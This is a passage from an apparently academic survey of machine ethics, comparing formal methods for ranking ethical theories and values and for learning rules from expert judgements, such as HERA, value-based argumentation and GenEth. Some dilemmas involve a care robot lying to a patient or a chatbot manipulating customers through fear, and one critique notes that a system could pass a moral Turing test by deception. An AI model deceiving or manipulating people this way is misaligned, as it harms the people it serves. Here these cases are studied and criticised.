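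Robin can also judge other agents. Little John gives to Peter, who isn't poor as far as Robin knows, so Robin judges Little John unethical. If the program uses Little John's beliefs instead, including that Peter is poor, the verdict changes to ethical. Such substitutions could help compare systems, because they separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about ethics.

Whether a case can test an order over theories depends on the kind of dilemma it poses. Cointe and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice in which an ethical principle doesn't indicate the best option. For Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, it is a situation where any decision overrides one of the agent's principles. Without the tie-breaking, B's choice is a dilemma by the first definition but not the second, because refusing to answer overrides nothing. An order over theories makes a difference only when no option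 satisfies them all, as with the doctor's three treatments. Even then, it determines only which theory the agent goes against and doesn't remove the conflict.

### One theory first, the other for ties

*A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, 2018) restricts the choice to two theories, deontology and utilitarianism. It ranks possible outcomes, or worlds, in two ways, by how well they respect duties and by their utility. The user chooses the main ranking, which is duty for a deontological machine and utility for a utilitarian one. The comparison is lexicographic, so the other ranking only breaks ties.

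Their summary and examples support this reading, but their formal definition does not. Under that definition, one world is at least as good as another if either order ranks it so, which means two worlds are equal when the orders rank them in opposite ways.

In an example from an intensive care unit, robot i can kill one patient to provide organs for others, and robot j can withhold an expensive painkiller from a second patient to save money. With duty as the main order, the best world is the one in which neither robot harms its patient, and the worst is the one in which both do. The two worlds in which only one does are equal under duty, and utility breaks the tie in favour of the one where j withholds the painkiller and i does not kill. Under the formal definition, all four worlds would be equal, and neither robot would have an ethical reason to refrain.

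Neither robot controls the outcome alone, so the system uses STIT logic ("seeing to it that"), which represents a robot's choice as the set of worlds it leaves open. One choice is better than another if every world in it is at least as good as every world in the other, and some world in it is strictly better than some world in the other. By this definition, robot i ought to keep its patient alive. Robot j may either give or withhold the painkiller, because neither choice is better than the other. If j gives it, i might still kill its patient, and that world ranks below the one in which j withholds it and i does not kill. Baniasadi and colleagues report that j ought to give the painkiller, but this doesn't follow from the definition.

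A similar difficulty affects their home-care example. A fire alarm sounds, with no sign of fire, just when an elderly woman needs her medicine. With duty as the main order, the robot gives her the medicine first. If only utility counted, it would call the fire brigade first. But when duty is added to break ties in the utility order, neither choice is better, because the tie-break ranks one of the medicine worlds above one of the fire-brigade worlds.

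In the remaining example, a bus veers into the lane of a self-driving car on a bridge. Utility favours driving off the bridge, and duty favours trying to squeeze past. Neither order contains a tie, so the theory that comes second has no influence. Baniasadi and colleagues encoded the three examples in IDP, a knowledge-base system. They entered the orders by hand and say they are not assessing whether either order is right.

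### HERA and changing contexts

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is the software library behind IMMANUEL. Lindner and colleagues describe each situation once, as a list of actions and consequences, equations that link them, the agent's intentions, and a number for how good or bad each item is. HERA then applies several theories to this description. These include utilitarianism and the Pareto principle, which permits an option unless another is better in some respect and worse in none. The principle of double effect also depends on intentions and causes, where y is a cause of z if both are true and z would have been false without y.

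They applied these three theories to three dilemmas:

- A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.
- An overloaded boat will sink, drowning everyone, unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard.
- A care robot can get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't.

Utilitarianism requires the action in every case. The Pareto principle permits either option for the trolley and the lie, but requires throwing the man overboard, since he dies either way and the others can be saved. Double effect permits diverting the trolley and throwing the man overboard, but forbids the lie. In the model, Mr Smith's false belief is the means of getting him to exercise, but the man's death is not the means of saving the boat.

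Suppose a robot acted whenever all its theories permitted the action and otherwise asked a person. It would ask about the lie, but it would throw the man overboard without asking, because all its theories permit that.

Few people would want a robot to do that, so agreement between theories is weaker evidence of acceptability than Lindner and colleagues suggest. The theories also share their inputs, so a mistake in the utilities or the causal equations can make them all give wrong verdicts. Using disagreement as a signal to ask has better support. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which utilitarianism and the Pareto principle disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. Their own three dilemmas add little support, because they picked the theories for giving different verdicts on those dilemmas.

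*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, puts HERA inside a BDI agent called JUNO, whose moral settings change with the context. A context specification pairs a condition, such as "it is night", with an update that can change the utilities, the record of who benefits or suffers from each outcome, the system's goals and the facts it assumes. The ethical theory stays the same, because each JUNO agent has one HERA reasoner, which might be utilitarian or Kantian, and uses it in every context.

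Their simplest example is a home that decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth +1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. Switching the light off therefore scores −9 in the evening and +1 at night, so the home waits until night. If two contexts can apply at the same time, their updates must agree on any utility or effect that both set.

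Dennis and colleagues show how a model checker can verify that every context preserves key values of the users. Such a check could catch, for instance, a night-time update that accidentally made saving electricity more important than safety. It would not establish that the agent has the right theory, and the theory still matters once the context is fixed. JUNO's night settings count being awake as bad for the residents. Suppose there is a fire and the home must wake them to get them out. Double effect forbids this, just as it forbade turning on the lights in the other smart home. HERA's Kantian reasoner uses a different condition:

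∀p (means(p) → end(p))

Anyone the action uses as a means must also benefit from one of its goals. The residents benefit from being safe, so the home may wake them.

This Kantian rule is also very different from the one in Berreby and colleagues' framework. Applied to the doctor's treatments, it would forbid Gamma, as long as the model lists the patients who die separately from those who recover. It would not forbid Alpha or Beta, because nobody's death contributes to a cure in either treatment.

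### Who justifies the order

In all these systems, a person supplies the order or picks the theory. Cointe and colleagues give no argument for Robin Hood's preferences, and Baniasadi and colleagues advise users to choose the main theory according to their needs. The dilemmas offer little help with these choices, because the researchers selected the dilemmas and mostly had no independent answer to compare with the program's.

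A ranking of ethical theories is hard to justify without assuming one of them. A designer who puts duty above utility because machines that do so cause less harm is giving a consequentialist reason. If she does it because no benefit can override a person's rights, she is restating deontology. She could reply that a hospital board or a legislature may adopt a ranking because people with different outlooks can accept it. That seems a reasonable way to make policy, but it gives no reason to think the ranking is correct. A designer who can't defend any ranking could instead weight the theories by how confident she is in each.

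Leaving the order open is worse. Boissier and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people combine parts of several principles to argue for a view they already hold. A system with many theories and no fixed order makes this easy for its operator. A hospital that wanted to use Gamma could appeal to act utilitarianism, and one that preferred Alpha could appeal to the least-bad rule. If the hospital has to fix the order before it knows the case, it can't pick a theory to suit the outcome it wants.

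A designer could extend JUNO to select the theory by context too, applying duties in ordinary care and utility in emergencies. This would mostly replace the question of which theory is right with the question of when each applies. Someone would have to decide where an emergency begins, and a person who thinks that duties matter most in emergencies would reject the arrangement. Replacing the question can still help when the new one is easier. People who will never agree about Kant and utilitarianism may well agree that visibility matters less at night, and engineers can check whether the program follows that rule. JUNO has this advantage because its contexts adjust settings within a single theory. Using contexts to choose between theories would probably bring the original disagreement back.

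## Values ranked by the people concerned

A system can take a ranking of values from each person or group with a stake in the decision and report which conclusions follow from each ranking, so a designer who cannot defend one ranking does not have to impose one. Value-based argumentation, which Bench-Capon proposed in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, works this way.

The case for using people's own rankings of values rests on the claim that people can disagree about what to do without any of them being mistaken. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, take an argument for this from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world, so enough information should settle a factual dispute. But people act to make the world fit what they want, and many futures are possible. Perfectly rational people with perfect information could therefore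 still choose differently because they value different things.

In Bench-Capon's example, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still put their own value first. Judges disagree in a similar way. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that between 2000 and 2018 the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases by five votes to four, and they see no reason to call the minority irrational. A program that returned a single verdict on such a question would hide the value judgement behind it.

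### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon starts from the argumentation frameworks that Phan Minh Dung defined in 1995. A framework is a pair

AF = ⟨AR, attacks⟩

where AR is a set of arguments and attacks(A, B) means that A is an objection to B. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without spoiling it, so it represents a complete position that a person could hold.

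In Ana's case, the arguments "call for help, because she may die" and "don't call, because she has refused" attack each other. This produces two preferred extensions, one containing each argument, and the framework provides no reason to choose between them. The answer set program for Ana also left the choice open when both of its duties were defaults.

A value-based framework adds three items:

VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

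V is a set of values, val assigns each argument the value it promotes or protects, and P is the set of audiences. An audience is a person or group, represented by its ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for audience a exactly when

attacks(A, B) and not (val(B) ≻ₐ val(A)).

An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, even if the two values are the same, they tie, or the audience has not compared them. If the audience ranks life above autonomy, the argument for calling help survives and defeats the argument against. If it ranks autonomy above life, the robot should not call.

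Statements of fact have the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so nobody can reject the fact that Ana has fallen just because it is inconvenient.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if only some do, and indefensible if none does. An argument can be objectively acceptable even if another argument attacks it. Suppose a₁ attacks a₂, a₂ attacks b, and b attacks a₁, where a₁ and a₂ promote one value and b promotes another. Every audience accepts b. If an audience ranks b's value higher, a₂'s attack on b fails. If it ranks the other value higher, b's attack on a₁ fails, so a₁ defeats a₂, which is b's only attacker.

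Finding out what one audience should accept is usually easy. If its ranking has no ties and no circle of attacks involves only one value, there is exactly one preferred extension, and a fast algorithm finds it. The main attraction of the approach is learning which conclusions hold whatever the ranking, but this is also the hardest part to compute. Deciding whether every audience accepts an argument is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether at least one does is NP-complete, so no known method for either problem is fast in every case. Ten values already allow more than 3.6 million strict rankings.

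### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, applied the method to an existing ethical puzzle. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some soon. Carla keeps insulin in her house, which Hal doesn't have permission to enter. If he takes it, she will die later unless one of them can pay for a replacement.

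Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he had no money, because nobody should die of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal cannot be obliged to compensate Carla even when he can.

The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. It uses two values, life and freedom, and a person who runs out of money loses freedom. The model treats each person's life and freedom separately, which gives four values: Hal's life (LH), Carla's life (LC), Hal's freedom (FH) and Carla's freedom (FC).

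Atkinson and Bench-Capon build each argument from a template: in these circumstances, perform this action, to bring about this result, which achieves a goal and promotes a value. A second template covers actions that avoid damage to a value. Objections come from a list of 17 critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action damages some other value. Eight of the resulting 13 arguments recommend an action:

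| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | LH | none |
| A2: If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die | LC | A1 |
| A3: Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she lives and keeps her money | LC, FC | A2, A5 |
| A5: Hal should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives and he keeps his money | LC, FH | A2, A3 |
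| A7: Carla should not buy more, because she would lose her money | FC | A5 |
| A11: If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, because replacing it would use up her money | FC | A1 |
| A12: Hal should take it but not compensate her, because he would lose his money | FH | A3 |
| A13: If Hal has no money, he should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives | LC | A2 |

The other five arguments are factual claims: Carla has money (A4) or has none (A6), Hal has money (A9) or has none (A10), and Hal can't compensate anyone without money (A8).

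Suppose only Hal has money. The facts defeat A8, and they also defeat A5 and A13 because Carla can't buy insulin. An impartial audience ranks the two lives equally and puts both above either person's freedom. A12's attack on A3 therefore fails, because Carla's life outranks Hal's money, and A3 then defeats A2. A11's attack on A1 also fails, because Hal's life outranks Carla's money. A1 and A3 are both undefeated, so Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla.

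A selfish Hal ranks both of his own values above both of Carla's. For him A12 defeats A3, which leaves nothing to defeat A2. But A2 does not defeat A1, because he ranks his life above Carla's. He should take the insulin and keep his money, and Carla will die.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider five rankings, all of which put each person's life above that same person's freedom. Their conditions give these results:

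| Hal's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: LH > FH > LC > FC | take | take | take, don't pay | take, don't pay |
| Self-interested: LH > LC > FH > FC | take | take | take and pay | take, don't pay |
| Impartial: LH = LC > FH = FC | don't take | take | take, and pay | take, paying optional |
| Noble: LC > LH > FC > FH | don't take | take | take and pay | take and pay |
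| Sacrificial: LC > FC > LH > FH | don't take | don't take | take only if he pays | take only if he pays |

Every audience accepts that Hal has no duty to pay when he has no money. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, every audience also accepts arguments A7, A11 and A12, because nothing attacks them. These arguments are therefore objectively acceptable, but they don't settle what anyone should do. They only give somebody a reason to keep their money, and that reason affects the decision only if the audience ranks the money high enough.

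The near-agreements are more informative. When only Hal has money, every ranking except the selfish one supports paying. The impartial ranking supports Christie's view in the original dispute that a penniless Hal may take the insulin if Carla can replace it. But this doesn't excuse him when he has money and she doesn't, because A8 no longer applies.

The printed list of attacks differs from this evaluation in two places. In the list, A12 attacks A5, but the evaluation works only if A12 attacks A3. The list also includes an attack by A9 on A11, which the evaluation does not count. That attack makes sense because A11 assumes that Hal has no money. If it counted, A11 would not hold for every audience, and a sacrificial Hal with money would have reason to take the insulin and pay.

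A more serious problem arises when neither has money. One of them must die, and an impartial audience ranks their lives equally, yet under the framework Hal should not take the insulin. This is because A2 attacks A1 but A1 does not attack A2, and an attack succeeds when the values tie. If the two arguments attacked each other, Hal could do either, which would better fit Atkinson and Bench-Capon's remark that an even-handed legislator would be indifferent between the two deaths. The impartial audience's verdict therefore depends on whether the attack runs one way or both, and Marek Sergot's rival encoding shows that there are other ways to formalise the story.

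Hal also doesn't know whether Carla has money, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon require an action to be acceptable in every situation he might be in. If Hal has money, taking the insulin and paying for it meets this requirement under the impartial ranking. If he has none, the ranking requires him to take it if Carla has money and forbids it if she doesn't. They call taking it "excusable" because only a sacrificial ranking would forbid it whether or not Carla has money.

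They and their colleagues tested the model in two simulations, after adding details such as whether the chemist was open and whether a person's need was critical. The first simulation confirmed the analysis, but this is mainly evidence of conformance because the simulation used the same kind of arguments and rankings. The second added a state that could supply insulin and fine Hal. When Hal and Carla were both selfish, Carla never bought insulin if she expected the state to provide it. The researchers point out that a policy maker would want to know this.

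### Preferences that depend on context

These audiences' rankings stay fixed, but a legal system's ranking of values may depend on the circumstances. It might put public health above freedom of movement only if there is an epidemic and voluntary measures have failed. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) treats legal rules as conditional preferences of this kind. LogiKEy is a method for building formal theories of law and ethics and testing them with automated provers.

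It has four layers. The bottom layer is higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. The second defines a logic of preference within the first. The third adds a vocabulary for legal values, and the top layer contains particular cases, here disputes about the ownership of wild animals.

The preference logic starts with a relation s ⪯ t, meaning that state t is at least as good as state s. The relation need not compare every pair. The encoding treats each proposition as a function that returns true or false for each state, so a prover for higher-order logic can reason about it directly. Extending the comparison from single states to values is less straightforward, because many states may promote the same value. Two of the available definitions are:

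- φ ⪯AA ψ: every ψ-state is at least as good as every φ-state.
- φ ⪯AE ψ: for every φ-state, some ψ-state is at least as good.

Two people who agree on the order of three options can still disagree about whether one value counts for at least as much as another, if one uses AA and the other uses AE. The robot that ranked life, privacy and property in that order preferred the ambulance to the neighbour, and the neighbour to waiting. Under AA, life does not count for at least as much as privacy, because the ambulance protects privacy and is better than the neighbour, who protects life. Under AE it does, because the ambulance protects life and no option is better. Privacy also counts for at least as much as life under AE, since the ambulance protects both.

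*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* reports that AE, but not AA, meets the paper's minimum conditions for combining values. The provers, which run inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, check general facts about the logic, such as the equivalence of two definitions of AE. They also run sanity checks at each layer and assess the legal cases.

As with the aircraft, a proof establishes only conformance to the encoded preferences, not whether courts hold them. The cases provide limited evidence about this because the researchers revise the theory, and if necessary the logic, until general principles and particular judgements fit together. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but testing it would require cases that were not used in the revisions.

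### Thresholds instead of a ranking

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, let people differ without asking them to rank anything. Each agent sets a threshold t(v) for every value v and gives each proposition p a weight w(p, v) for how well it satisfies that value. The agent accepts p if

w(p, v) ≥ t(v) for every v.

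If a weight is undetermined, the proposition passes for that value. Someone who cares little about the taste of coffee has a low threshold for taste and will drink any cup, while a fussier person has a higher threshold and will reject a bad one.

An agent may perform an action only if it accepts everything the action newly brings about. In the worked example, the agent requires a score of at least 2 on value P and at least 1 on value Q. Proposition p₁ scores 1 on P, so the agent rejects it, even though it scores 2 on Q. A high score on one value can't compensate for a low score on another. The planner excludes any action that would make p₁ true, including one that would also reach the goal.

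This method handles the idea of "enough" better than a ranking does, but it may leave no permissible action. Each of the robot's three options for Ana failed to protect one value, so an agent that insisted on all three values would reject every option. Wyner and colleagues leave the question of how to choose a less than acceptable action to future work. The basic version also lets an agent leave an unacceptable situation unchanged, so a care robot that found someone on the floor could be allowed to leave them there. A stricter version requires the agent's actions to remove any unacceptable conditions present at the start. Wyner and colleagues implemented the basic mechanism in the programming language Prolog and ran it on their small abstract examples, which shows that the definitions work but not that real people's thresholds would produce sensible plans.

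### What would count as a wrong answer

A system that accepts every ranking can still make errors of fact or conformance. Hal can't justify keeping his money by denying that Carla is penniless, because truth comes first for every audience. A program that told a selfish Hal to pay would have applied his ranking incorrectly. But if every ranking is equally good, nothing is wrong with the selfish Hal's decision to let Carla die, and the approach has no account of adequacy.

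Defenders of value-based argumentation reply that its reasons remain open to inspection. To defend his decision, Hal has to say that his money matters more than Carla's life, and other people can reject that claim. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, argues that value-based argumentation makes reasons easier to inspect than following rules or maximising utility does. The system can list which arguments it accepted, which it rejected and which preferences led to those results, whereas a single trade-off may be hard to find in a complicated utility function. He recommends fixed rules for small systems whose situations the designer can foresee, consequentialist search for larger but well-defined problems, and value-based argumentation where agents need information from one another.

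People can inspect a ranking to find what to object to, but they still need a standard to judge it by. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's standard is that morality treats people equally. By this standard, an action that only the selfish ranking supports is not morally permissible, and a legislator may use only the impartial ranking. This seems right, but it means they do not treat all rankings as equally good.

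Bench-Capon concedes that preferences between values are subjective, but looks for a firmer basis in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. On this view, it is selfish to put one's own higher needs above another person's more basic ones. He tests this on the fable in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper then begs for food in winter. The hierarchy implies that the ant should give up its feast to keep the grasshopper alive. Yet Bench-Capon argues that the ant may refuse, because idleness would spread if nobody punished it. The hierarchy therefore reduces disagreement but doesn't end it, since his conclusion also depends on views about desert and deterrence that the hierarchy doesn't include.

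Inspection also depends on the list of values being accurate and complete. Hal could relabel his money as "security" and sound more respectable. An opponent who notices the label can challenge it, because one of the critical questions is whether a value is legitimate. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, describe a harder case, a program for allocating school places that is meant to promote equality but doesn't represent it. The program contains only conditions such as whether a pupil has a disability or has reached a certain grade, so a reader would have to infer the value from the program's effects.

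Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles and found that many systems rank values, some partially and some totally, while others give them numerical weights. They also found the concept of preference unclear. Someone who prefers apples to oranges may be choosing the better taste, in which case a ranking of fruit records the wrong thing. It is also unclear whether a preference should stay fixed when the situation changes. The most common limitation in the articles is computational complexity, followed by doubts about whether a method works outside its original application. Morgan and Wyner ask for realistic dilemmas and data that researchers could use to compare methods.

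Having several audiences also creates a practical problem for a machine that has to act. Ana, her daughter and the company that owns the robot may rank privacy and life differently. The robot can show what follows from each ranking, but it can't both call for help and refrain. Somebody must decide whose ranking prevails or how to combine the rankings, which is the subject of *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019). For a care robot, somebody has to make that decision before Ana falls, whereas a system that only gives advice can leave it to the people who receive its report.

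## Rankings learned from expert judgements

People who disagree about how to rank life and privacy may still agree on what the robot should do for Ana. Anderson and Anderson (2014) build on this possibility in *GenEth*. They maintain that ethicists agree about many particular cases, both on the right action and on the features that make it right. A program can infer the priorities from these cases, so nobody has to write a ranking first.

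They also expect people to agree more readily on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, they think machines should not make the decision. The program outputs a short set of rules, each traceable to the cases that produced it. Someone who objects to a machine's choice can look up the relevant case and dispute it, which is probably easier than disputing an abstract ranking of values.

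### Duties that can give way

The approach takes its account of moral conflict from the philosopher W. D. Ross. For Ross, a prima facie duty is one that a person should try to satisfy but that a stronger duty can sometimes override. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. When these duties conflict, he leaves the decision to intuition.

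Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty that supported it was the most important. They keep Ross's idea of several duties and add a procedure for deciding between them. They base the procedure on the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, moving back and forth between principles and judgements about cases and revising the principles as new cases require.

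Their program MedEthEx advises health workers on one type of dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, which comes from Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. Each action gets a level for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. On autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous refusal is informed and sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

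This scheme allows 18 cases, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. For each duty, the table shows the preferred action's level minus the other action's level.

| Case | Preferred action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Patient refuses relief from the symptoms of a virus because of a false rumour | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
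| 3. Patient in denial about incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Patient, probably depressed, refuses safe surgery for a facial growth | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

No lexicographic ranking of the three duties gives these four answers. If autonomy came first, the worker would always accept the refusal, because accepting always scores higher on autonomy. If either of the other duties came first, the worker would keep pressing the religious patient to take the antibiotic.

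No set of fixed weights fits all four cases either. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 3 requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b must be greater than a. But Case 1 requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be greater than n + b. Anderson and colleagues rejected linear weights for this kind of reason, although Dyoub and colleagues later described MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. The result depends on the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal made the difference on autonomy 6 instead of 3, the weights n = 2, b = 2 and a = 3 would fit all four cases.

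### Learning when one action supersedes another

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program receives positive and negative examples of a relation and searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. In MedEthEx the relation is supersedes(A1, A2), which means action A1 is ethically preferable to A2. The four training cases are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each produces the negative ones.

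Write ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for A1's level minus A2's level on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Leaving out the bounds that every case meets, the program learned this definition:

```
supersedes(A1, A2) ←
     ΔA ≥ 3
  or ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
  or ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
  or ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2
```

For the patient who refuses the antibiotic, accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, +2) and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1). With accepting as A1, the differences are −4, −4 and 3. The first line holds because ΔA is 3, so accepting supersedes trying again. With the actions swapped, the differences are 4, 4 and −3, and no line holds. The program therefore advises the worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

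Suppose the worker suspects that the patient is acting out of fear, so that the refusal is not fully autonomous. Accepting then scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The differences become −4, −4 and 2, and accepting no longer supersedes trying again. With trying again as A1, they are 4, 4 and −2, which satisfies the third and fourth lines, so the program advises the worker to try again. Changing one score by one point has reversed the advice in a matter of life and death. The interface has questions to help users set the levels, but users still have to judge how free a refusal is, which may be the hardest moral question in the case.

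The definition, applied to all 18 cases, accepts every fully autonomous refusal and challenges any other refusal if accepting it would lead to preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues think this supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. This support is weak because the judgements used to train the program came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on the team. The program added a general rule consistent with those judgements, which Ross had not provided.

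### From one dilemma to any domain

The same team's EthEl applies the method to eldercare, mainly to remind a patient to take her medication. Ethicists can use GenEth to develop rules for any domain. The program starts without a list of duties. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features and says which action is preferable, and GenEth infers whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

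If two cases have the same feature levels but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases, widen the scale for an existing feature or withdraw one of the answers. This makes people state distinctions they might otherwise leave vague. But an ethicist could also defend a mistaken answer by adding a feature, and the program cannot distinguish a real moral distinction from an invented one.

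Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in charge. Leaving the driver in charge scores 2 higher than taking control on respect for the driver's autonomy, and the two actions score the same on the other duties. GenEth begins with a rule that prefers any action to any other, then tightens it to Δautonomy ≥ −1 so that it no longer prefers taking control in this case. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take control. Taking control scores 2 lower on autonomy, so the first rule doesn't cover it. GenEth adds the alternative Δlane ≥ 1 and restricts the first rule to actions with Δlane ≥ −1.

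After six cases the rule had five alternatives:

```
     Δlane ≥ 1
  or Δavoid_collision ≥ 1
  or Δavoid_harm ≥ 1
  or Δspeed_limit ≥ 1 and Δavoid_harm ≥ −1
  or Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
     and Δspeed_limit ≥ −1 and Δavoid_harm ≥ −1
```

The fourth alternative lets the car take over from a speeding driver. It doesn't apply to a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, because taking control would then score 2 lower on avoiding harm.

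### The ethical Turing test

Anderson and Anderson tested the learned rules on people, which few of the designers in earlier sections did. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains (reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving) and compared their answers with the program's. They call this an ethical Turing test, which a machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists'. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, about 88%. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did on 17 of the 28.

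One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The perfect score suggests that the rules extend to new cases as their trainer would extend them, but it is little evidence that other ethicists would accept them.

About 60% of the questions repeated training cases, including all six driving cases. GenEth's rules fit their training cases by design, so the program could only repeat the answers it had learned on these questions. Agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the trainer's judgements, but only the remaining 40% tested what the program had inferred.

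The percentage also needs a baseline. In four of the six driving cases the right answer is to take control, so a program that always took control would be right in two-thirds of them without any ethical reasoning. Anderson and Anderson expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant features more pointedly. This might remove misunderstandings, but it could also raise the score without improving the rules, by steering the ethicists towards the features the program uses.

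### Is agreement the right standard?

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral Turing test, which Allen and colleagues introduced in 2000, applies the idea to morality. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating an autonomous system, even if the test uses scenarios about actions for which someone would be morally accountable. A system might pass by deception or with inadequate reasoning behind its answers. It might also behave worse than it could, because the test only requires it to match people. They recommend verification instead. They say designers should make the system transparent by explicitly representing how it uses norms to make decisions, so that others can check the process as well as the answers.

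Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that such tests measure how well an agent talks about morality, not whether it performs morally significant actions.

Much of this criticism is weaker against GenEth, whose test compares choices between actions and doesn't require anyone to mistake the program for a person. Hidden or inadequate reasoning is a smaller worry because anyone can read the learned rules and trace the clause behind a choice to particular cases. Engineers could also verify that a machine follows the rules, as Arnold and Scheutz want, but this wouldn't show that the rules are adequate. Comparing the program's choices with the judgements of ethicists who did not train it provides some evidence of adequacy, so a designer has reason to use both methods.

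Thomas and Hussain's criticism still applies. The ethicists answered written questions that described the situation for them, whereas a car would have to recognise from its sensors that the driver was heading for a hospital. The broader dispute over such tests continues. Bohn defended them in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Diane Proudfoot replied, and Bohn responded in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

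### Learned rules for a chatbot

Later work combines this kind of learning with answer set programming. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, point out that a company's code of conduct makes abstract demands, such as honesty, but lacks the detailed rules a customer-service chatbot would need to apply them. They start the chatbot with a few hand-written rules, such as one that says giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then enters customers' requests and possible responses and labels each response ethical or unethical. A learning program called ILED revises the rules as the examples arrive.

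In the first example, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. The program's first hypothesis is that every answer is unethical. A second answer, which does have supporting evidence and which the trainer accepts, makes the program narrow the rule to unsupported answers. The third answer tells the customer that they will get fat without the product. It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer rejects it. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. By then the program has learned two rules:

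```
unethical(X) ← answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X)
unethical(X) ← answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X)
```

These two rules are easy enough to read that a person can spot a problem in them. Dyoub and colleagues also wanted to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness, but the rules allow this if the chatbot's claims are true and supported. In the fourth example, the trainer may have had a harmless emotional appeal in mind. But the vocabulary has only one term, "exploitEmotions", for both harmless appeals and manipulation, so the program cannot learn the difference until someone adds another. Dyoub and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, since they used a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations to future work.

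### Reasons learned from a moral judge

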